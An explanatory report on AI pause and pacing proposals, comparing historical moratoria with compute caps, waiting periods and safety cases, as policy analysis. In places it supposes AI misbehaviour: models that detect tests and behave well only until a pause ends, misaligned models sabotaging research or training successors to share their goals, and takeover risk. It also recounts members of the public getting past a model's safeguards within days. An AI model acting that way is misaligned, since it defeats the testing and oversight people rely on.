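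Other treaties offer little guidance on how to end a pause. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined eight cases, each a treaty or a pair of related treaties, on subjects from nuclear weapons to the ozone layer. None specifies a goal that would end the whole treaty once met. Most specify only how long the treaty lasts or how a country can leave. Finke also graded possible conditions for ending an AI agreement, mainly on whether they would track the real danger, whether everyone could tell when they had been met, and how much freedom they would leave to governments.

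A pause with a fixed term, such as five years, has a clear end date, but that date has no connection with the state of safety research. Companies that expected the limits to expire could also spend the last year preparing huge training runs, which would add to the overhang.

Scientific consensus is a more direct test of whether AI is safe, but FLI's 2025 statement relies on it without specifying who would decide when it has been reached. A government might also accept the experts' view of the danger but care more than they do about lost jobs or lost growth. Finke suggests that a council might judge progress on specific problems instead of giving a single verdict on whether AI is safe.

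Governments might instead agree to resume when the risk falls below a threshold, such as a 1% chance of a catastrophe within 25 years. But experts' estimates of that chance differ by tens of percentage points, so whether the risk had fallen far enough would depend mostly on whom the governments asked. Carlsmith's reasoning also suggests that the best time to resume depends on how fast the risk is falling as well as on its level.

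Tests on actual models would give firmer numbers, but a model can pass a test without being safe. Finke describes a system that developers had protected against attempts to get harmful answers from it. Paid testers spent about 3,000 hours on it, and none got past the protections on all ten test questions. After the developers opened the testing to the public, several people did so within five days. A model that can detect a test is an even harder problem, because it might behave well only until the pause ends. Developers could reasonably be required to pass such tests before resuming research, but passing would not be sufficient.

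Finke does not grade public consent, the second condition in FLI's statement. It serves a different purpose from the other conditions, since a vote can show whether people accept a risk but not how large the risk is. Their acceptance still matters because they would bear the consequences of a mistake. Democracies could measure consent through elections, referendums or repeated polls. It is much less clear how anyone would measure it in China, where people cannot freely campaign against government policy. People might also vote to end a pause because they were tired of it, even if the danger remained. It therefore makes more sense to require public consent in addition to a safety condition than instead of one, though requiring both would make a pause harder to end.

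Finke recommends a compromise in which the agreement would last five years, while a new organisation proposed conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments could not agree on conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A country could leave in exceptional circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to complete a frontier data centre. The short notice would let members respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up, but it would also give the remaining members little time to react if one left to race.

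The two proposals differ most in what happens when governments disagree. Under Finke's plan, a country that wanted to end the pause could reject every condition and wait for the agreement to expire, so people who worry that a pause would never end should prefer this plan. People who fear extinction more than delay should prefer the draft by Scher and colleagues, because a country that wanted the pause to continue could refuse to change it.

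The choice would matter less if governments relaxed the limits in steps. Finke expects them to raise the compute limit gradually, so a mistaken decision would allow a somewhat larger model rather than an unrestricted race. In an emergency, the draft would let the head of the technical body reverse such a step immediately, but the reversal would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

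## Have research moratoria worked before?

Scientists and governments have halted research over safety concerns several times since the 1950s. Supporters of an AI pause cite these halts as evidence that people can put off promising work, while opponents point to how the halts ended.

### Do societies give up valuable technologies?

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, made a broad case for restraint to people who feared AI but thought it futile to try to slow it down. She lists about ten technologies that she guesses have advanced or spread far more slowly than they could have because people worried about safety or ethics, including nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s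 to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year.

Grace also thinks economic pressure is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, expected that attempts to slow AI through regulation would fail. He thought that politicians, voters and businesses like research because it creates jobs and cures diseases, and that a campaign against it would make AI researchers see safety advocates as enemies. The vaccine ban is a fair counterexample to his point about cures, since regulators blocked that research for decades.

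A bigger weakness in Grace's list is that much of the restraint was local. France banned fracking in 2011 while American production boomed, and Germany closed its nuclear power stations while China built dozens. A country that closes its reactors at least avoids accidents at them, but a country that gave up superintelligence could still be harmed if a system built elsewhere escaped control. Human cloning and the genetic modification of babies are better examples because, as Grace notes, many countries have avoided them without an explicit agreement.

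### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford put off further work with DNA from a tumour virus after a colleague warned that the DNA might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In July 1974 he and ten other prominent scientists asked researchers worldwide to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

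*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) acknowledged that the dangers it described were potential, not demonstrated. It proposed that during the halt the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) study the hazards, develop ways to contain the new organisms and write guidelines, and that an international meeting early the next year decide what to do next.

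Nobody inspected laboratories during the recombinant DNA moratorium. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The moratorium ended after seven months, when about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended resuming most of the work with safeguards matched to each experiment's estimated risk, but still deferring some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

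During the moratorium, the participants realised that they could breed bacteria too weak to live outside a laboratory. For some experiments, the NIH guidelines of 1976 required strains in which only about one in 100 million bacteria would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH paid for most of the research, so it could enforce the guidelines by withholding money. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that private companies followed the guidelines voluntarily.

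The feared dangers turned out to be "effectively nonexistent", in the words of MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study of the Asilomar conference by Grace. The halt is therefore no evidence that a moratorium can prevent a disaster, but it is good evidence that scientists can stop, do a defined piece of safety work and start again without losing much. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) finds that the local rules adopted around Boston even helped the biotechnology industry grow there.

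In a 2025 essay in *Science*, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Hurlbut argues that letting scientists govern themselves protected their autonomy for a while but eventually bred distrust. The organisers had kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda, although both worried people at the time.

### Nuclear tests, 1958–63

Governments had much stronger reasons to cheat on a halt to nuclear testing. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, and the fallout alarmed people around the world. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how this alarm pushed the three governments towards a moratorium. The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it was stopping. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year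 from 31 October if the others did the same, while they negotiated a permanent ban. All three countries hurried through more tests before the deadline.

The Soviet Union carried out two nuclear tests after the United States had suspended its own. Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, declared that this freed the United States from its offer to suspend testing, but he continued the suspension. At the end of 1959 he let the formal commitment lapse and promised only to give notice before any new test. For the next 20 months, the halt depended on each side expecting the other to refrain from testing.

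No inspectors checked compliance. Experts from both sides had agreed in 1958 that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But the governments could not agree on who would staff the posts or how often inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor. By early 1963 Kennedy would have accepted five or six visits a year, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was.

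The moratorium on nuclear testing collapsed on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, when the Soviet Union began a series of tests it had prepared in secret. It carried out more than 40 in two months. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until the following spring. In a speech the White House published as *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), Kennedy promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He said a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never take place.

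Before the nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain together averaged about 39 atmospheric tests a year. In 1961 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union carried out more than 200 tests, or over 100 a year. The later figure includes underground tests, and the Berlin crisis added to the pressure to test, but the surge resembles what people who worry about overhang expect after an AI pause.

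*Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) describes how American weapon designers at the Los Alamos laboratory used the halt in testing to re-examine puzzling results from earlier tests. In June 1959, two of them warned that in several weapons, an accident that set off the ordinary explosive might also cause a nuclear explosion. With Eisenhower's approval, the laboratory then secretly carried out 35 experiments using too little uranium or plutonium for a real nuclear explosion. The largest released as much energy as four-tenths of a pound of ordinary explosive, and officials decided that such experiments did not count as weapon tests.

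The designers could replace one unsafe design because they happened to have fully tested a safer version before the halt in testing. A bomb with the safer design later fell from a crashing B-52 at Palomares in Spain. Its conventional explosive went off but did not cause a nuclear explosion. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that a nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times more likely with the old design. The designers could not repair another weapon until testing resumed.

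This history bears on the dispute over whether safety research needs more capable AI models. Designers found a grave fault by studying data they already had, as Amodei hopes researchers will do with present models. But they could not fix every weapon without the tests that the moratorium ruled out, which is close to Belrose's objection. Thorn and Westervelt, writing for a laboratory with an interest in testing, conclude that a moratorium can cause serious trouble for a nuclear power.

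In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which they could not agree how to verify. The treaty largely ended the superpowers' contribution to fallout, though France and China ignored it and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward. It did little to slow the arms race, because the superpowers moved their tests underground. American officials also saw what they considered Soviet "technical violations", but an informal understanding spared both sides public criticism, according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013).

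### Gain-of-function research, 2014–17

Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new or stronger abilities. In 2011 two laboratories revealed that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 flu researchers voluntarily stopped such work for about a year. In 2014 American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and flu samples and found forgotten vials of smallpox. That October the White House paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious.

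The government enforced the pause through its control of grants. This made compliance easy to check, but the government could only ask other countries and privately funded laboratories to stop. The pause initially affected 21 projects, and the NIH later let ten of them continue. Meanwhile, an advisory board and a commissioned study of more than 1,000 pages assessed the risks and benefits. Officials ended the pause in December 2017, after adopting a process for reviewing proposals before funding them.

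The pause had a clear task, and officials completed it, but they took three years to write a procedure for a small group of projects and did not settle the argument about how dangerous the research was. The research became far more controversial after the Covid-19 pandemic, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension of funding.

### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm in ways that the resulting children can pass on. Restraint on it has no single starting date and continues today. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit in Washington called it irresponsible to create children this way until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society. FLI set two very similar conditions for superintelligence ten years later. Nobody has met the conditions for genome editing,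 although scientists have continued to edit embryos in the laboratory.

Many national laws and ethics committees restrict the use of edited embryos to start a pregnancy, though no worldwide treaty does. In a survey published in 2020, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited the practice, though five of those 75 allowed exceptions.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A few foreign scientists had known of his plans, but none stopped him or warned the public. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made such experiments a specific crime.

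The breach exposed weak oversight but did not start a race. Most scientists condemned He Jiankui, and few people had much to gain from copying him. A pause on superintelligence probably could not survive a successful breach. One edited pregnancy directly affects a few people, whereas a single uncontrolled superintelligence might be the disaster the pause was meant to prevent.

### How similar is frontier AI?

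The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six cases somewhat similar to AI in which private actors restrained themselves with little government involvement. Such restraint seemed more likely when the field was small, the risk was obvious, respected scientists supported action and the government looked ready to step in. The table compares the four precedents with frontier AI on features like these.

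| Case | Who had to stop | Commercial or military value | Could others see a breach? | Agreement on the danger | Task for the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A small field, mostly publicly funded | Little at the time | Not easily, but colleagues might hear of it | Broad concern, some dissent | Assess hazards and design containment |
| Nuclear tests | Three governments | Very high military value | Easily in the atmosphere, less so underground | Disputed, though fallout alarmed the public | Negotiate a permanent ban |
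| Gain-of-function research | 21 projects with US funding | Low | Easily in funded projects | Experts divided | Write a review policy |
| Genome editing | Clinics and laboratories worldwide | Low so far | Often only after a birth | Broad agreement that it is too early | Make it safe and seek public agreement |
| Frontier AI | A few companies, mainly in two countries | Very high for both | Fairly easily for huge training runs, hardly at all for small projects | Experts divided | Study and align present models, with no agreed finish |

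Frontier AI has most in common with nuclear testing, because rival powers see it as important to their security and only a few of them can do the most advanced work. Cold War enemies kept the 1958 testing moratorium for almost three years without inspections, but it ended with almost no warning for the side that had prepared less. The 1963 treaty banned only the tests that each side could detect for itself, and the superpowers moved their testing underground, which the treaty still allowed. An AI agreement that limited only huge training runs could similarly shift developers' work to better algorithms and post-training.

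The recombinant-DNA halt is a more encouraging example of researchers acting on their own, but it was easier to arrange because the leaders of the field called for it and nobody yet had a product to sell. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, observed that AI researchers, by contrast, rarely led efforts to deal with the risks of AI. That changed in July 2026, when founders and chief scientists of leading companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". But the signatories have investors and competitors, which the biologists of 1974 mostly did not.

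Four famous cases are not enough to estimate a success rate, because people remember the moratoria that took effect better than the many appeals that nobody followed, such as the 2023 letter on AI. People may also have quietly decided not to develop some technologies, which would leave little trace in the historical record. The cases do disprove the claim that nobody ever stops valuable research. They also weaken the claim that a pause would never end, since scientists and officials deliberately ended two of the four within just over three years. But in none of them did rival powers give up, for decades, a technology that each believed could decide the balance of power, as a long prohibition on superintelligence would require.

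## What would slowing down achieve without stopping?

Developers who reject a moratorium can still promise to stop if a model turns out to be dangerous, or they can keep working but limit how fast capabilities grow. AI companies began making such promises in 2023. Anthropic withdrew the best-known one in February 2026, and most detailed proposals since then would limit speed instead.

### Promises to stop later

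*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a conditional pause across several companies. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its work and notify the others, who would pause similar work. They would study the danger, add safeguards and resume once they met a safety threshold. The scheme could be voluntary, set by contract, run by a shared auditor or required by law. Because the others would pause too, a company would not fall behind by reporting a danger. But each company would have a reason to test less thoroughly, since a failed test would halt its own work, and agreements between competitors raise antitrust problems.

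A responsible scaling policy is a conditional pause that a company adopts for itself. The company lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and the safeguards each would require. If a model gains one of these abilities before the required safeguards are ready, the company stops. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar frameworks.

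In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky wrote that he would have paused AI worldwide if the choice had been his alone. Since it was not, he recommended a compromise in which companies would stop only if tests found signs of danger. People who thought the danger was remote could accept that condition, and so could people who thought it was close, because they would expect a stop soon. He did not see these policies as a substitute for regulation. Karnofsky had a personal interest in the question, as he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and he later joined the company.

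Under its original policy, Anthropic would not train a model unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were good enough. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to stop unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping while competitors raced ahead would help nobody. The company also said that its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. The new policy requires regular public risk reports and separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

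Chris Painter of METR worried that without clear thresholds, the danger could build up gradually without setting off an alarm. In November the organisers of a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited the change among their reasons, according to The Next Web.

Anthropic's reasons are serious, but they also applied in 2023, when the company already had competitors. A promise to stop is hardest to keep when the danger arrives and rivals are close behind, so a company acting alone is likely to drop the promise just when it would start to matter.

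### Amodei's plan and Anthropic's first steps

Seven months later, Amodei argued that the whole industry should slow down. His September essay proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order.

The first step is embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. They matter for any slowdown because they could confirm that a company had postponed a training run. The next step is for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would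 try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were working inside the company by the end of November. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps across the industry, and Amodei now wants a law to require them.

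That law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. As Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises it, Amodei's November outline has five principles:

- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block internal training as well as releases.
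- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit.** Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- **Pacing the frontier.** Companies could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The last principle is close to the promise that Anthropic dropped in February, except that it would bind every frontier company. This is consistent with Kaplan's reason for dropping it. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and does not want companies to escape liability for harm just by obeying the new rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points.

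Anthropic also took several steps of its own, which Parekh says it presents as experiments rather than permanent commitments. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to research more capable models, although safety and security staff may use it. It postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. It separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse. Dozens of technical staff had already moved from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others were moving. The company had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its systems.

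These steps require real sacrifices, and moving senior researchers is harder to reverse than changing a date. But Anthropic has no obligation to continue any of them. In November it did roughly what it had declined to promise in February, and it could stop just as freely.

### Limits on computing power

One way to slow a company down is to make it use most of its chips for work other than making its models more capable. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes requiring companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors inside each company would check how it used its chips, and the government would measure the models' abilities and adjust the percentages if progress was too fast.

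A company would keep earning money under this rule because it could sell more access to its existing models. If the customer share were 100%, the rule would become a full pause. The AI Futures Project suggests the rule as a stopgap that the government could introduce with almost no preparation.

Safety research and capability research overlap so much that a regulator could not reliably separate them, so a company could spend its 25% safety share on capabilities. Requiring companies to publish whatever they do with the share is meant to discourage this, because a company would gain little if its competitors got the results too. But companies might then keep their best code out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant to their real systems. The AI Futures Project would start with a share of about 5%, let companies withhold some code, and raise the share once the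 arrangement worked.

A developer could cheat in several ways. A friendly company could pose as a customer, use the developer's models to produce training data and send the data back. The developer could also train on its real customers' conversations. The August proposal would forbid both, but auditors would still have to find any chips that the developer had not declared.

By November the group favoured a direct cap on capability research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes a version in which a company logs and classifies every job on its chips and publishes the totals, which an outside auditor verifies. Work that improves both safety and capabilities counts towards the cap. In a hypothetical example, capability research falls from 64% of computing power to 19%, while the share for customers rises from 19% to 51%.

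On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) accept that determined cheating would defeat the basic method, but argue that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company with a 15% cap could use 21%, two-fifths more than the rule allows.

Other methods of slowing down also depend on verified accounts of how companies use their compute, because a company could break almost any rule by doing the forbidden work on chips that auditors cannot see (Lifland, 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*). A government that has not chosen a method could therefore start by requiring these accounts.

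### Limits on which models do the research

Another approach lets companies keep their chips but restricts which AI models they may use for research. In August the AI Futures Project suggested allowing only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. A company could train and sell a new model, but its own researchers would have to keep using an older one.

This rule would keep the newest models away from the work where a misaligned one could do the most harm, for example by sabotaging research or training its successor to share its goals. The public would also see a model's abilities before the company used it to build the next one. The rule would have the largest effect if AI was greatly speeding up research. People who doubt that this is happening would have little reason to object, because they would expect the rule to slow very little.

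Amodei's waiting period is a shorter version of the same rule. He proposes 60 to 90 days to begin with, and an agency could extend the period substantially. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how it might run:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model and sends an auditor its "hash", a short code that identifies the exact weights.
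2. For a set number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90, staff may use that copy only for safety testing. They may also continue training it.
3. After that, the company can use the copy for other work.
4. In an emergency, the auditor can release a particular copy early, for example to fight a harmful model that is already causing damage.

The rule would cover a model if it was substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, so a company could not avoid the rule through a series of small improvements. The company could still understate a model's abilities or describe ordinary research as safety testing. Auditors would have to judge what counts as AI research, which is harder than counting chips.

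A California bill shows how an exemption can weaken such rules. State senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 8 December 2026. From April 2027 it would cap research computing and impose a waiting period, though the draft doesn't specify the percentage or the number of days. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), whose group has advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it but warn that it exempts models trained with less than 10²⁵ operations. Algorithms may already be improving so fast that a new model below that limit could outperform the larger, older models that the waiting period allows. A company could then do its research with small new models.

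They also found that a startup could do AI research with a large developer's newest model, and the results might reach the developer. Each developer could choose how to measure its computing power, and independent checks of the published figures would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

elifland and romeo judge caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both. A cap slows research immediately. A waiting period does more later, when AI models do most of the research and the difference between an old model and a new one matters more.

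### Safety cases

All of these rules slow research whether or not it is dangerous. A limit on risk would instead let a company go as fast as it could show to be safe. Under the August proposal, several independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work over some future period would lead to an irreversible disaster. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require the company to keep it below a limit, such as 1% a month.

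The AI Futures Project gives an example of where such a number might come from. Assessors estimate that AI would take 18 months at full speed to go from automating all programming to outperforming top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of an AI takeover. They think regulation could reduce this to about 40% without letting China get ahead. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the total is

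1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42%.

If regulation stretched the same period to 30 months, the total risk at 1% a month would be about 60%, so a slower pace would need a lower monthly limit. The AI Futures Project calls even 1% "enormously high". American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

In August the group considered a well-run version of this system the ideal. A fixed cap gains most of its time early, while models are still fairly weak, whereas a risk limit would slow companies most when the danger was greatest. It would also reward them for choosing safer designs, such as models whose reasoning people can read, even if those designs were less efficient. But the group already thought the system would need long preparation, and it worried that companies would pressure the assessors or that a government would use the assessments to punish a company it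 disliked.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published by the AI Futures Project on 30 November, Westover (2026) argues against relying on safety cases for now. One of Westover's two main reasons is that a model can be dangerous before anyone deploys it, because another country could steal the model or the methods behind it if the company's security is poor. Westover compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes might work less well than expected.

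The other reason is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a highly capable model is safe. Assessors would have to rely on disputed judgements, under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover expects that companies would carry on much as before, but "now with a stamp of approval". Companies might also avoid testing their models on risky tasks, since a bad result could force them to stop. The post proposes simpler limits in the meantime, such as barring companies from using models less than six months old in AI research, while researchers develop better ways to assess risk.

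The AI Futures Project's position changed mainly in its urgency. In August it had already listed safety cases last of its four options, to follow simpler measures. Some of its members thought at the time that immediate aggressive pacing would be neutral or only slightly good, but by November Lifland wanted companies to begin as soon as possible.

Amodei is open to caps but prefers blocking models that lack adequate safeguards, because that would give companies an incentive to build safer technology. This is an advantage over a cap, which treats careful and careless companies alike. But blocking depends on assessors who can tell whether safeguards are adequate. Anthropic's own checks missed serious misbehaviour in the incidents of 2026, which is good reason to doubt that assessors can do this yet. Leicht suggests combining input limits, safety gates and speed limits in sequence, which would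 at least avoid depending on any one of them.

### How much time would each method gain?

The AI Futures Project has used its model of AI progress to estimate how long these measures would delay later milestones. The table also includes estimates that Gould and Bostock (2026) made with the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Measure | Main assumption | Estimated delay |
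|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Other research continues | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Applies throughout the period of rapid progress | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks. Nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks. Superintelligence: 37 days |
| 60–90 day waiting period | Applies to every improvement from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months. Nearly all white-collar work: 3.5–5 months. Superintelligence: 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
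| 15% cap on computing for capability research | Starts in January 2027 | Intelligence explosion: about a year |

The six-week delay gains so little because research continues. Anthropic postponed one training run, but its researchers can keep improving algorithms and data, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find. It should therefore produce a better model than a run in November would have. The main loss is the help the new model would have given researchers during those six weeks. As a rough illustration, if the new model would have made research 5–7% faster, doing without it for 42 days would lose two or three days of progress. Lifland thinks the modeled estimate of the delay is slightly too low.

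Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay could matter commercially even if it set the company's research back only a few days, because customers may go elsewhere when a product is six weeks late. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and the number of days lost is a poor measure of those benefits. If six weeks of security work stopped a foreign government from stealing the model, the delay would have been well worth it.

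A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. Researchers have to build each model with help from an older one, so it arrives later and delays its successor. A 60-day wait could therefore postpone superintelligence by 126 days. The effect is no larger because researchers can always use the best model that has finished its wait, which is only slightly behind the newest.

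These numbers are all rough. Lifland's are the middle values of wide ranges, and he calls it generous to assume that a 60–90 day rule would start in January 2027 and cover every improvement. Gould and Bostock's results come from the same model, so they are not an independent check. If AI speeds up research less than the model assumes, a waiting period would delay progress less, but it would also be less necessary.

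Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but by these estimates a 60-day wait would gain only about a third of a year, and Anthropic's 14 days about a tenth, even if the rule applied throughout the period of rapid progress. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, gaining one year would take a wait of about six months. The 60 to 90 days Amodei suggests at first would be too short, but his proposal would let an agency lengthen the wait, so a law could still gain a year.

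### Too little or already too much?

Larsen and Dean think even a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to set up a more durable system. Amodei calls the strategy behind Anthropic's voluntary steps a "race to the top", because he believes a leading company can draw others towards better safety practices. But a company has to keep improving its models to stay in the lead, which speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the strategy's benefits don't justify this, because he finds even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate".

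A gradual approach that starts with small experiments may also not have time to become stricter if Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast is right. His middle estimate for an AI system as good as the best human AI researchers is May 2027, about a month after the California bill would take effect. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who report his estimate, place their own later in the year.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) argues that people worry too much about slowing AI more than necessary. She thinks too much regulation would do tiny harm compared with too little, and that people are unlikely to forget to restart a technology as useful as AI. She compares those who fear never restarting to someone on fire who refuses water in case they can never get warm again. Her argument is strongest if the alternative is extinction, and weaker for someone who puts that risk at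 a few percent and expects slower progress to cause many deaths.

The blogger wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that investment drives much of the recent progress in AI and depends on momentum. If a pause broke that momentum, investors might not come back, and a long "AI winter" could follow in which progress depended on slow improvements in chips. He considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

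This argument is against a pause, and it applies less to most forms of pacing. Under a cap, companies would have more computing power to sell to customers, so investors could still earn money, although they might pay less for a company whose models improved slowly. The first reaction to Anthropic's announcement was mild, and Parekh cites a Reuters report that its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. This is weak evidence of how investors would respond to a strict law, but it gives no sign that they regard every delay as the end of the boom.

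Leicht thinks even people who want fast progress may have a reason to support pacing, because a moderate speed limit could make politicians less likely to resort to blunt measures such as taking control of the industry.

Competition with China limits how far the United States could slow down alone. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated that the United States led by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. Parrack (2026) is more optimistic in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, because the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Computing power matters more as AI models do more of the research, since it limits how many of them a country can run. Even so, a cap that delayed American companies by a year would use up much of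 the margin that the AI Futures Project estimates, unless China also slowed down.

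## Can AI research continue while autonomous weapons are banned?

A government that fears some uses of AI could ban those uses without restricting research. Under the best-known plan of this kind, a treaty would ban autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, while AI research would continue with more money for safety work. The Future of Life Institute backed both the safety research and the ban in 2015, eight years before it asked for a pause.

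### Giving up AI, or giving up parts of it

People had already argued for years about whether to develop "strong AI", AI with general intelligence like a person's. In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in Wired magazine. Joy feared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because their products might copy themselves, and because a small group could misuse these technologies without rare materials or large factories. He saw only one realistic response, "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and even the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. He took the American decision to give up biological weapons as his model.

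Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy reviewed this and many other proposals in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, their survey from the end of 2014. Most of the writers they covered rejected a general halt to AI research. Sotala and Yampolskiy did too, because they knew of no case where people had permanently given up a technology as general and useful as AI. They also described the inventor Ray Kurzweil's narrower idea of "fine-grained relinquishment", in which people give up particular dangerous applications while general research continues.

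Joy's own example supports Kurzweil's idea better than his own. The United States stopped making biological weapons, but American biologists went on studying bacteria.

### The two letters of 2015

The Future of Life Institute's first open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), followed a conference the institute held in Puerto Rico in early January 2015. Galef (2015) announced the letter on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that AI might help to end disease and poverty, and recommended more research on making AI systems reliable and useful to society. They did not ask anyone to slow down, so the letter was in effect an answer to Joy, though it did not mention him.

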